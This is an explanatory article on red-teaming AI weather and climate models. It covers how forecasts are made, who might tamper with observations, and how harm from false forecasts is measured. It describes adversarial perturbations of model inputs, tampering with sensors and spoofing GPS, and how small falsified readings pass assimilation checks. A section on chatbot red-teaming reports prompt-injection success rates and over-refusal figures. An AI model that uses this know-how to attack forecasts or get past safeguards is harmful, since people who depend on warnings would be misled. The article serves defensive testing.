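# Red-teaming AI models of weather, climate and other physical systems

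## How AI weather and climate models work, and how chatbots are red-teamed

Red-teaming means assigning people to make a system fail, so that its owners learn of its weaknesses before an opponent exploits them or they cause an accident. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which American officers played the Soviet side, the red team, against their own forces. Computer security specialists later used the term for authorised break-ins, and since about 2022 AI companies have applied it mostly to chatbots, where testers try to get the model to write something it should not.

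An emulator is a machine-learning model that reproduces the behaviour of a physical system, or of a physics-based simulation of one. Engineers use emulators in place of slow simulations of airflow or mechanical stress, and climate scientists use them in place of climate models that need a supercomputer. Weather services use AI weather models, which predict later states of the atmosphere from its present state. A red team can't mislead these models through conversation, as it might a chatbot. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, still recommend red-teaming as one defence for AI forecasting, though they note that nobody has yet observed an attack on an operational system. How a red team could usefully test these models depends on how they produce a forecast.

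### One forecast, from observation to warning

National weather services across Europe rely on global forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body. A forecast there starts with observations. In a 2026 memorandum comparing the centre's physics-based and AI models, Niels Bormann and colleagues at ECMWF list the inputs: reports from land stations, ships, buoys, aircraft and weather balloons, microwave and infrared radiation measured from satellites, the bending of navigation-satellite signals as they pass through the air, winds inferred from moving clouds, and some rain rates from radar. Coverage is patchy, and many of the observations are indirect, such as satellite measurements of radiation from which temperature has to be inferred.

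Data assimilation turns this into a complete picture. It combines the observations with the background, a short forecast that started from the previous picture a few hours earlier. The principle shows in a single number. Suppose the background puts the temperature at some spot at 20 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 22 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. If the two errors are independent and neither value is biased, the best estimate moves from the background towards the reading by a fraction that depends on the squared errors:

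estimate = 20 + [1² / (1² + 2²)] × (22 − 20) = 20.4 °C

The more accurate the background, the less a single reading can change it. ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), does the same for the whole atmosphere over a twelve-hour window. It searches for the starting state whose short forecast best fits all the observations in the window while staying close to the background, and it gives less weight to mismatches where larger errors are expected. The software also discards readings that are implausibly far from the background. The result is the analysis, a gridded estimate of the atmosphere.

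A physics-based model such as ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) starts from the analysis and solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture forward in time, a few minutes per step. ECMWF's AI weather model, AIFS, starts from the same analysis. Instead of solving these equations, it uses a single learned function to predict the weather six hours ahead, and applies that function repeatedly to extend the forecast.

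In the last step, human forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center compare the output of many models, settle on an official track and intensity for each storm, and issue the forecasts and warnings that emergency managers act on. The whole process worked for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which announces the company's open cyclone model, credits the model with predicting the storm's rapid strengthening and landfall in time for the Center to warn early. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, agrees that the AI models predicted Melissa's likely track and intensity very early. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, he adds that traditional models did better on other storms and that a tool shouldn't be judged by one success or failure.

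### How a model learns from reanalysis

An AI weather model needs a long training record of past atmospheric conditions, with values at every grid point. Developers usually use ECMWF's ERA5, a reanalysis produced by running a single version of an assimilation system over decades of old observations. Archived forecasting analyses make poor training data because weather services changed their models over the years, and each change made the record less consistent.

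Training consists of many small corrections. The training program picks a moment in the record, gives the model the atmosphere at that moment and six hours before, and compares the model's output with the reanalysis for six hours later. It adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the difference, then repeats this for other moments. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, which describes the current ensemble version, the developers ran 300,000 of these steps on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022. They then ran 7,900 steps on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2018 to 2024, including prototype analyses from the IFS version that was about to go live. This second stage, called fine-tuning, prepares the model for daily use, when it starts from live analyses that differ in character from the reanalysis. All the training took about a week on 32 processors.

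The procedure rewards only closeness to the record. Mahendran and colleagues point out that nothing explicitly binds such a model to physical laws, so any conservation of mass or sensible balance between wind and pressure in its output comes from the record. Developers also decide which errors count most. In the AIFS version that ECMWF's memorandum examined, errors high in the atmosphere counted for less during training, and that version mostly did worse than IFS at the 50 hPa pressure level, roughly 20 kilometres up.

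Because the model knows only how to go six hours ahead, a longer forecast has to feed on its own output. The first step reads two real analyses. The second reads one analysis and one prediction, and from the third step on the model reads only what it has itself produced:

next state = f(current state, state six hours earlier)

A fifteen-day forecast repeats this sixty times. The current AIFS ensemble carries about ninety variables at each of roughly half a million grid points, so each state has close to fifty million values. The model outputs rainfall, cloud cover and sunlight at the ground but does not use them as input to the next step, so an error in a rainfall total does not affect later steps, while an error in humidity or wind carries into all of them.

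That loop makes the model harder to test, because by day five it is working from states that occur in no reanalysis. Whether those states still resemble the ones it learned from depends partly on how accurate the earlier steps were. Developers often reduce the problem by running the model for several steps at a time late in training and correcting it on the whole sequence. This helps for forecasts as long as the training sequences, but it's less clear how far beyond that the benefit extends.

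### Chaos, ensembles and skill

Even a perfect model's forecasts would eventually go wrong, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Two nearly identical states develop into quite different weather, even though both follow the same deterministic laws. The analysis always contains some error, so every forecast starts from a state slightly different from the real one, and the difference grows.

If the analysis is off by a quarter of a degree and errors double every two days (invented but plausible figures), the error is half a degree on day 2, 1 degree on day 4 and 8 degrees on day 10. Halving the initial error, at great expense in satellites and computing, would delay the 8-degree error only until day 12. Growth levels off once the error is as large as the difference between two days picked at random from the same season. At that range, the forecast is no more informative than a table of seasonal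 averages.

Forecasters handle this with ensembles. They run the forecast many times from slightly different starting states, often with small random variations in the model as well, and use the spread of results to measure uncertainty. If a storm comes ashore in Florida in 10 of 50 runs, called members, the chance is roughly one in five, provided that the ensemble's spread has matched its errors in the past. AI models can produce ensembles with little computing. Google DeepMind produces one fifteen-day forecast in under a minute on one of its chips, and went from 50 members per cyclone in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026, mainly to catch rare developments such as sudden strengthening. But adding members of the same model doesn't remove the errors they all share, so a thousand forecasts can agree and still be wrong.

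Skill is the word forecasters use for accuracy measured against some simple alternative, such as the seasonal average or the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. A common form of the score is

skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ error of the simple alternative)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the alternative scores 0. In the ECMWF memorandum, AIFS forecast errors are mostly 10 to 25 per cent smaller than those of IFS at middle and upper levels of the troposphere, which is the lowest 10 to 15 kilometres of the atmosphere, where most weather happens. Expressed as time gained, the improvement at day 5 is around half a day in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, about a day in the southern, and a day and a half in the tropics. The comparison covers two three-month periods, with IFS running at coarser resolution than in daily operation to save computing.

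Those are averages over large regions and whole seasons, and they cover only particular quantities, so they can hide important weaknesses. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes how ECMWF's AI model performed in the 2025 hurricane season. It was better than its physics-based counterpart at predicting where hurricanes would go, but had no skill in predicting how strong they would be. Google DeepMind's model did well at both. A global score for upper-level winds would not have revealed this difference.

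### Where the models are in use

ECMWF has run AIFS operationally alongside IFS since 25 February 2025. It added an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026, it upgraded both the single forecast and the ensemble to AIFS v2, the current version, and introduced a new version of IFS, Cycle 50r1 (ECMWF, 2026). AIFS v2 added the centre's first AI forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover.

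AIFS still depends on IFS, ECMWF's physics-based system. ECMWF's briefing material for the upgrade confirms that v2, like earlier versions, starts each forecast from an analysis produced by IFS's data assimilation. AIFS therefore inherits any errors in that analysis, and a change to IFS changes its input. The next such change, Cycle 50r2, is targeted for the second quarter of 2027 (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), published in November, presents real-time forecasts that an experimental model makes directly from observations, with no analysis in between. Such a system would not use the step that now compares every reading with a physics-based forecast.

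The US weather agency NOAA put its own set of AI models into operation in December 2025. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, describe the main one, AIGFS, as an emulator of NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System. Its developers built it by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model. NOAA also combines its AI ensemble with its physics-based one, and insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the combination consistently beat either ensemble alone in early testing. Hogsett attributes the general pattern to the two kinds of model making different kinds of error.

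The National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, when it began testing DeepMind's cyclone model (WJXT, *National Hurricane Center teams up with Google AI to improve hurricane forecasts*, 2025). The model was experimental at first, but as forecasters grew familiar with it during the season, they began using it as guidance for official forecasts. The Center's review of that season, quoted in the Miami Herald, found that the official forecasts generally beat most models, though DeepMind's ensemble average was slightly ahead at short range. Its lead seems to have widened in 2026. Through 6 September, DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the Center's own forecasts and all other publicly available models, according to figures that Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) attributes to James Franklin, a former branch chief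 at the Center. Unlike two years ago, forecasters now need a good reason to overrule such a model.

Outsiders can examine much of this software. ECMWF publishes the weights of AIFS, and Google DeepMind released the weights of its cyclone model and of WeatherNext 2 in August 2026. The company has since introduced *WeatherNext 3*, a global model with forecasts for every hour.

### Climate emulators

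A climate emulator can have much the same internal structure as a weather model, but people use it to estimate long-term statistics, such as how often Lisbon will have a dry winter in the 2060s, rather than the weather on a particular day. Chaos wipes out the influence of the starting state within weeks. After that, the statistics depend on external drivers such as sea surface temperature and the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. The user supplies these, and the emulator simulates weather consistent with them for years or decades. ACE2, a well-known emulator of the global atmosphere, works this way. At six hours per step, a simulated decade takes about 14,600 steps, compared with sixty for a fifteen-day forecast, so a bias too small to matter on any one day has time to build up.

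Some climate emulators, instead of stepping through time, translate coarse climate-model output into finer regional detail or directly estimate the outcome of an emission scenario. NeuralGCM is a hybrid, with learned components inside a framework of physical equations.

In *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) distinguish emulators that only copy a physics-based model from those that go beyond it. A copy can go through the same checks as the original and will share its biases. When an emulator adds something, such as a bias correction or a scenario that the physical model never ran, there is no original to compare it with. The periods that matter in climate research are also far beyond what anyone can verify directly. Scientists have been slow to adopt these tools. Of 60 papers that cited the emulator ACE2 by June 2026, Schmidt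 and colleagues found two that used it to learn something new in a practical application. A faulty climate emulator can therefore do less harm today than a faulty hurricane model, though that could change quickly.

### How a chatbot is red-teamed

AI companies now describe their red-teaming in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that they publish with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is a full recent example.

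Chatbot red-teaming depends on a written policy. OpenAI specifies which kinds of content and actions it disallows, with stricter rules for users under 18, and a test checks whether the model's response broke the policy. Without a written policy, two testers could disagree about whether the same response was a failure.

Four private firms then tried to get past the safeguards, using both human expertise and automated methods. Their interface showed which stage had blocked a request, information that ordinary users don't get. OpenAI's own testers saw more, including the model's written reasoning and the internal rules behind the safeguards. Much of the work was automated, with other AI models writing prompts, reading the responses and revising their approach. In one measured portion of this automated work, the model under attack alone used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time.

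A grader, often another AI model, scores each response, and the scores are combined into a rate. OpenAI reports the share of attacks that the model withstands. For persistent attackers it uses a stricter measure, which the model passes only if it withstands all *n* attempts. A model that withstands 99 per cent of attempts has only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of withstanding a hundred, if the attempts are independent. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, with 1,810 attacks that hid instructions in material the model was reading, attackers who had fifteen tries succeeded an estimated 8.5 per cent of the time, down from 27.0 per cent for the previous model.

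Testers also count needless refusals, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score perfectly. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless ones. For the earlier model, the figures were 66.2 and 99 per cent. Anthropic reports the same two measures for its model Claude Opus 5.

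The last stage is repair. OpenAI found new ways past Astra's safeguards in its internal searches and added countermeasures, which testers then continued to attack. They also reran attacks from earlier rounds to check whether old weaknesses had returned, and found no material relapse. The four outside firms found nothing that met the criteria for a serious finding. OpenAI picks many of its test cases because earlier models handled them badly, so it cautions that the failure rates do not estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

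The procedure works because a grader given the policy and the transcript can usually decide within seconds whether the response was harmful, since the transcript contains all the evidence. False statements are one exception because they can read exactly like true ones, though someone can look up most of the facts involved. To test for false statements, OpenAI starts from conversations in which users had flagged a mistake.

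A forecast can't be checked until the weather arrives. One map for next Thursday might show a hurricane coming ashore at Tampa, and another might show the same hurricane 200 kilometres further north. Both storms have a proper eye, winds that turn the right way and pressure that falls towards the centre. An experienced forecaster might prefer one map because of other models or the latest observations, but could not tell which was wrong by inspecting the maps alone. This kind of error is a silent failure, meaning that the output looks plausible and the model gives no sign that anything is wrong. By the time Thursday's weather shows which map was wrong, people have already evacuated or stayed at home. A climate emulator's projections out to 2080 can't be checked this way in time to be of use.

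## Who or what can make a forecast wrong, and how to measure the harm

Testers first need a threat model, a list of the ways a system could fail and of who or what could cause each failure. Security researchers usually build theirs around an attacker. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) set out an attacker's goals, capabilities and constraints before they attack GenCast, a Google DeepMind ensemble model. Guides to red-teaming chatbots also focus on attackers. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) recommends an adversarial mindset and sorts attacks by where they enter a model's development or use. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes red-teaming as emulating real-world attacks on whole systems.

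Deliberate attacks are only a small part of what can make a weather model's forecast wrong. If a rain gauge reports no rain during a storm, somebody may have filled it with silicone, or a bird may have nested in it. The reading is equally wrong either way, and testers who consider only vandalism will miss accidental faults. Other failures involve neither a bad reading nor an attacker. A weather service may upgrade its software and slightly change the AI model's input, a storm may be stronger than any in the training record, or a forecaster may misread a correct map.

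General risk assessment can already cover both adversarial and non-adversarial threats. *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline of a US standards institute guide by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, lets assessors choose a scope that includes both. Intent still matters because it changes which errors testers should look for. An attacker keeps the change small enough to escape notice and picks the direction that does the most damage, whereas an accidental change can be any size and has no particular aim.

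### Four questions about each failure

The same four questions apply to accidents and attacks: what caused the failure, where it entered the forecasting chain, what access it required, and whether anyone would notice before people act on the forecast.

| Failure | Cause | Point of entry | Access required | Would anyone notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered observations | A state, a trader, someone with an insurance claim | Instrument or data link | Physical access, or a break-in to a network | Often, if the reading is implausible; less likely if the change is small |
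| Adversarial perturbation | A state or another well-resourced group | Observations or analysis | Control of some input and, in practice, the model's weights | Probably not from the input alone |
| Missing observations | A satellite fault or a broken data link | Observations | None | The gap, yes; its effect on the forecast, not always |
| Changed inputs | An upgrade to the assimilation system or an instrument | Analysis | None beyond routine maintenance | The upgrade has a known date, but the errors may take weeks to show |
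| Weather more extreme than the training data | An unprecedented event | The AI model itself | None | Perhaps, if a physics-based model disagrees |
| Emulator used for conditions nobody has observed | A user's choice of scenario or design | The conditions the user supplies | Ordinary use | Unlikely without an independent simulation or experiment |
| Too much trust in a model | A forecaster's misreading or habit | The forecast office | None | Only if a colleague or other evidence prompts a second look |
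| Too little trust in a model | Unfamiliarity, or memory of earlier errors | The forecast office | None | Usually only afterwards |

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, computed to push the output towards a chosen error. Changed inputs, record-breaking weather and unobserved conditions all involve distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Overreliance, or too much trust, means following a model's output despite other available evidence that should have led the person to depart from it.

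In six of the eight rows, the forecast can go wrong without an opponent or special access. The entries in the last column are judgements that testing could overturn. The point of entry matters because each check covers only part of the chain. For example, ECMWF's check of observations against the background can't catch an error that arises later, inside the AI model.

### Who would want a false forecast

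Mahendran and colleagues wrote their white paper at the IT company Eviden for Destination Earth, an EU programme of detailed Earth simulations that ECMWF helps to run. They see several motives for manipulation. Some people could gain financially, because projected flood risk influences insurance costs and property prices, and expected weather influences agriculture, energy and commodity trading. Others might want to sway public opinion, particularly through climate models. In a period of hybrid warfare, a state might even tamper with data from its own weather satellites.

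*FABLE* (2025) presents an attack aimed at chosen locations and describes how a trader might profit from it. The attacker makes the model predict heavy rain where none is coming and holds investments that gain when markets react. During a drought, for example, the attacker could bet on grain prices falling.

Between July 2016 and June 2017, two Colorado farmers tampered with rain gauges to collect on federal crop insurance that pays out when rainfall is below normal. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado says in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2024) that they covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone and cut their wires. Some of the gauges belonged to the national weather agency. Both farmers went to prison, and together they agreed to pay more than 6.5 million dollars. They wanted to falsify the record of past rain and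 had no interest in the forecast. But their methods required no knowledge of any model, and neither does crude tampering with a thermometer, of the kind at issue in a later case involving a weather sensor in Paris.

States have also shown an interest in weather services. In 2015 Australian officials found malware on the network of the national Bureau of Meteorology, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Threat Report* (2016) attributes the main intrusion to a foreign intelligence service. The intruders searched for documents, copied an unknown number of them, and probably had every password on the network. The report mentions no altered forecasts. It describes ordinary criminal ransomware on the same network as the most significant threat to the Bureau's data and continuity of operations, so sophisticated attackers are not the only ones worth considering.

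Security researchers still emphasise sophisticated attackers. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their attack on GenCast is beyond typical cybercriminals but promising for a state. Countries with partly conflicting interests run nearly a hundred weather satellites in polar orbit, and the researchers estimate that the attack needs less influence over the input than one such satellite provides. Even an idealised statistical check caught only about 3 per cent of their manipulations. They conclude that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless the services can fully trust their data sources. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed another attack in *Forecasting Fails* and also call for robust safeguards.

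Mahendran and colleagues know the GenCast attack and are calmer about it. They consider such attacks theoretical for now, and think that a real one would take substantial expertise and sustained effort. They also rank the types of attack:

- Manipulated inputs to a working model are the most serious. The attacker would usually have to breach an instrument, a transmission or a data centre first.
- Poisoned training data is "quite impractical". It would affect only future models, and most developers train on well-documented records such as ERA5, where others could easily spot a change. A system that retrains continuously would be more exposed.
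- Altered model weights are possible but a smaller risk in weather forecasting than in other fields.
- Model theft is "largely irrelevant" at ECMWF, which gives its models away. It could still matter to a company that sells forecasts from a private one.

Publishing a model's weights makes stealing them pointless, but it also helps attackers manipulate the model's inputs. An attacker who can download the model has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of its structure and weights, and can use gradients, as in training, to compute which small change to the input does the most damage. Without the weights, an attacker has to try different changes and see how the forecast responds. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that a thousand tries, a low number for this kind of attack, would take about 500 days on a system that produces a forecast every twelve hours.

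The disagreement is mostly about likelihood, and there is little evidence about it. The absence of known attacks is only weak reassurance, because ECMWF's AI model has been in operation for less than two years and security researchers worry about attacks that nobody would notice. By contrast, instruments fail and software changes every year. It seems reasonable to test for deliberate manipulation of inputs, largely set aside theft and poisoning at open centres like ECMWF, and spend much of the effort on failures that involve no attacker. The effort spent on each should depend on the harm it could do.

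### What a wrong forecast costs

A wrong forecast does harm when somebody acts on it and ends up worse off than they would have been with an accurate one, so testers need to measure that person's loss. They can't judge a forecast of 150 millimetres of rain by checking it against a written policy, as a grader can with a chatbot's response.

Meteorologists have had a simple way to do this since the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, gives the standard version. Someone can pay a cost C to protect against a weather event. If they don't pay and the event happens, they lose L. If they don't pay and nothing happens, they lose nothing. Let p be the chance of the event:

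expected cost of protecting = C

expected cost of not protecting = p × L

Protecting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, which is the same as

p > C/L

A person should take protective action whenever the forecast probability is above the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it would prevent. This rule holds if the probabilities are reliable, meaning that events forecast at 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time.

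Securing a site against a storm might cost a builder 10,000 dollars, and the builder would lose 100,000 dollars if a storm hit the site unsecured. The ratio of cost to loss, C/L, is then 0.1, so the builder should secure the site whenever the forecast probability of a storm is above 10 per cent. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) also uses a ratio of 0.1 to explain this rule.

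In a concealed event, a fault or an attacker makes the forecast too low. Suppose the true chance of a storm is 30 per cent but the forecast gives 5 per cent. The builder doesn't protect and expects to lose 0.3 × 100,000 = 30,000 dollars, instead of the 10,000 that protection would have cost, so the harm is 20,000 dollars. In a fabricated event, the forecast is too high. If the true chance is 2 per cent and the forecast gives 60 per cent, the builder spends 10,000 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 2,000, so the harm is 8,000 dollars.

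The size of the forecast error is a poor guide to these amounts. If an error had lowered the forecast from 30 per cent to 12, the builder would still have paid for protection, so the error would have cost nothing. A drop from 11 per cent to 9 would have changed the decision, but at an expected cost of only 1,000. The harm also depends on who uses the forecast. A neighbour with the same possible loss but a protection cost of 25,000 would change their decision after the drop from 30 per cent to 12, at an expected cost of 5,000.

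Nobody knows the true chance of an event on any single day, so testers need many past cases with known outcomes. They can add up what a given user would have paid across those cases when following the normal forecasts, then do the same for forecasts made from tampered, missing or changed inputs, and measure the harm as the difference between the two totals.

Richardson points out that the rule assumes users can put a number on every consequence and care only about the long-run average. A town that might lose lives can't easily put a figure on L, and a small firm that a single storm would bankrupt may sensibly protect itself even when the probability of a storm is well below the threshold. Testers can partly address these limits by trying a range of ratios.

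Developers of AI weather models already use the method to compare accuracy. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies it to forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that models provided little or no value for rain and wind when C/L was below 0.01, which means for users whose protection costs less than 1 per cent of what they could lose. Ensemble size may be part of the reason, since the smallest probability above zero that a simple count of 50 members can give is 2 per cent. Richardson found in an idealised study that, for rare events, such users could benefit from several hundred members.

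### Concealed and fabricated events need separate scores

A concealed storm costs the user at most L − C, when the storm was certain and the user would otherwise have protected against it. A fabricated storm costs at most C, when no storm was possible. For the builder, these maximums are 90,000 and 10,000. C/L tends to be low in practice: Richardson cites studies that put it at 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.03 for drying raisins. At those values, the worst concealed event costs between 7 and 49 times as much as the worst fabricated one. But an attacker has more chances to fabricate a storm, since they can do so on any day of the year, not only when a real one is coming.

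A combined error rate doesn't distinguish missed storms from false alarms. Suppose two models each issue yes-or-no storm warnings for 1,000 days, 50 of which bring a storm, and both are wrong on 40 days. Both have an error rate of 4%, even if one model's errors are all missed storms and the other's are all false alarms.

| | Storms warned of | False alarms | Storms missed | Total cost if C = 10,000 | Total cost if C = 60,000 |
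|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 10 | 1.7 million | 5.2 million |
| Model B | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3.3 million | 4.8 million |
| No forecast, never protect | – | – | 50 | 5 million | 5 million |

With L at 100,000 in both cases, the builder does far better with model A. A user who pays 60,000 for protection does better with B, and would be better off ignoring A than using it. No single score could have ranked the models correctly for both users. Richardson notes that, in general, value depends on two independent measures, such as the share of events correctly forecast and the share of quiet days with a false alarm.

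ECMWF's models show a similar trade-off. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) compared IFS with AIFS for cities exposed to weather hazards. In some southern European cities, the physics-based IFS was more sensitive to coming events and served users better when protection was cheap. AIFS raised fewer false alarms and was better when protection was expensive.

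Even a score built around decisions can miss one of the two errors. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared an AI ensemble with ECMWF's physics-based one on simulated decisions about frost protection, heat protection and wind power, and found that the ranking of the models could change even between similar tasks. One of their measures is the gap between the cost a user expects from the forecast and the cost the user bears. In the builder's case, this measure works well for the concealed storm. The 5 per cent forecast implies an expected loss of 5,000, but the real figure is 30,000, so the gap is 25,000. For the fabricated storm the gap is zero, because the builder expects to pay 10,000 for protection and does, without learning that the money was wasted. Raeth and Ludwig also look at the cost itself, which would show the waste.

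One obvious safeguard is to consult a physics-based model whenever the AI model predicts something extreme. Imgrund and colleagues note that this might expose an invented hurricane but not a hidden one, because a calm forecast never triggers the check. A test made up only of invented events would therefore greatly overstate how well the safeguard works.

Fabricated events do a further kind of damage, which shows up later. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate q to the calculation, the probability that people act on a warning. The expected cost after a warning becomes

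q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

A warning of a storm with a true chance of 30 per cent costs each user in the builder's position 10,000 if everyone complies. If earlier false alarms have reduced compliance to 60 per cent, the average cost rises to 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 30,000 = 18,000, even though this forecast was right. Olivetti and colleagues include a penalty for the trust lost through repeated false alarms. Testers who score each forecast on its own will undercount the harm from a run of false alarms.

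## Tampered observations and what data assimilation lets through

In April 2026 the French weather service, Météo-France, went to the police about its weather station at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport. The temperature reading there had jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and 5 °C on the evening of 15 April. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the air on the second evening was cooling from an afternoon peak of 18.8 °C when the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes and the humidity plunged. Each jump set the day's official high, which Polymarket, a website for betting on real-world events, used to settle bets on the temperature in Paris. People had bet about 1.4 million dollars on those two days, more than twice the usual amount for each day.

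One trader bet $119 on 15 April and made $21,398, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The bet was about twenty times the trader's usual stake, and the trader later deleted the account. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. Météo-France said it filed its complaint because of physical findings on an instrument as well as the sensor data, in a statement published in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*.

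The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national office for combating cybercrime. The French gambling regulator, ANJ, reported this in a July statement, *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), shortly after ordering internet providers to block Polymarket. On 31 August, Claims Journal (2026) still called it "suspected tampering", and public reports up to then mention no arrest or charge.

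The jumps, the payouts and the complaint are established. The readings were almost certainly false, given the physical findings and the normal temperatures nearby. But the claim that somebody heated the sensor on purpose is still an allegation, and nobody has publicly shown that the winning trader was involved. The hair dryer in the headlines comes from online rumours, which Euronews (2026) describes as unverified. No report mentions an effect on any forecast, whether by an AI model or not. Polymarket paid out on the reading itself, so a cheat wouldn't have needed to change a forecast.

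The case suggests that one person at one instrument might be enough to falsify an official reading. Traders and independent meteorologists spotted the jumps, as did Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport. Their detection is less reassuring than it looks, because they all had reasons to watch that thermometer and few weather stations are watched so closely.

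### Navigation signals and weather balloons

Interference with satellite navigation can corrupt weather data even when that isn't its purpose. Around 800 stations worldwide release weather balloons, mostly once or twice a day. Each balloon carries a radiosonde, a small instrument package that measures temperature and humidity on the way up and radios the values to the ground. Most radiosondes have no wind sensor. The balloon drifts with the air, so its GPS track gives the wind speed and direction.

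The balloon's position matters for the other measurements too. An ascent takes about two hours and can carry the instruments 200 kilometres or more sideways (Ingleby 2025, *Diagnostics of radiosonde uncertainties*). ECMWF used to treat every measurement as if the balloon had gone straight up. When it began using the reported positions, the typical mismatch between balloon and background in the stratosphere shrank by 5 to 10 per cent. A false position therefore produces a false wind and also puts a correct temperature in the wrong place.

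CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a guide for air traffic services, describes jamming as signals that disrupt a service without being designed to mislead. When a balloon's radiosonde is jammed, it loses its position and leaves a gap in the wind data. Spoofing imitates the satellites' signals, so the radiosonde keeps reporting a position, but the wrong one.

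*The Impact of GPS Interference in the Middle East* (Ieropoulos, 2024) shows that GPS interference has caused real balloons to report false positions. Ieropoulos picked up the balloons' transmissions with simple radio equipment and mapped their reported positions from October 2023 to June 2024. The map includes a cluster of false positions around Beirut, the first from 18 November 2023. Ieropoulos doesn't trace the interfering signals to a particular transmitter, but the Israeli military confirmed during those months that it was blocking GPS, which missiles and drones use to find their targets.

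Ieropoulos also writes that such interference makes forecasts less accurate, but did not measure the effect on any forecast. The study doesn't show what weather services did with the balloons' data, and they may have thrown much of it away. Simple checks would catch a balloon that seems to hang motionless over Beirut, because it implies still air at heights where the wind may be blowing at 40 metres per second. A false position that drifts slowly away from the true one would be harder to catch. A drift of 1 metre per second would change the measured wind by a plausible 1 metre per second at every height, and perhaps do the same to the measurements from every other balloon within range of the transmitter.

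Interference is also common outside the Middle East. The Map Room's *More on Suspected Russian GPS Interference in the Baltic* (2025), a blog's summary of news coverage, cites a report by the Baltic states that jamming disrupted 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. The Swedish transport agency received 55 reports of disruption from pilots in 2023 and 733 in the first eight months of 2025. These figures cover aircraft, not balloons, but weather services also use observations from aircraft. Ieropoulos suggests tracking balloons by triangulation and using receivers that compare several satellite systems. Such receivers would help less where interference affects the American, Russian, European and Chinese systems together, as it does in the eastern Mediterranean.

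### How the checks treat a bad reading

Weather services expect bad readings, because some instrument is always faulty. Their software can run the first checks without a forecast, by discarding values that are impossible or far outside the local climate and by comparing each reading with the one before it. The Paris station's climate summary, *Fiche climatologique*, gives an average daily high of 15.8 °C for April and a record of 28.6 °C. An April reading of 21.9 °C would therefore pass a check against the local climate, though a rise of 5 °C in twelve minutes might fail a check on the rate of change.

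The assimilation system then compares the reading with the background. It interpolates the background to the time and place of the observation. For a satellite it also calculates how much radiation the instrument should have measured if the background were right. The difference between observation and background is called the departure. To judge whether a departure is suspicious, the system divides it by the size of difference that it would normally expect:

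score = |y − b| / √(σo² + σb²)

Here y is the observation, b is the background's value for it, and σo and σb are their typical errors. The errors are squared and added because independent errors can either reinforce or partly cancel each other. σo includes both instrument error and the mismatch in scale between the observation and the model. A thermometer, for example, measures the air at one point, while the model's value represents a whole grid cell.

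Suppose, for illustration, that both typical errors are 1 °C and that the software rejects any reading with a score above 4. Real limits vary with the kind of observation. A temperature reading 6 °C above the background scores 6 / √2 = 4.2, so the software rejects it and it doesn't affect the analysis.

If a reading passes, the analysis moves by a fraction of the departure, as in the earlier 20 °C example. In general form:

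weight = σb² / (σb² + σo²)

With both errors at 1 °C, the weight is one half. Suppose the background is exactly right and the thermometer reads 0.5 °C too high. The score is 0.35, so the reading passes easily and makes the analysis 0.25 °C too warm, half the thermometer's error.

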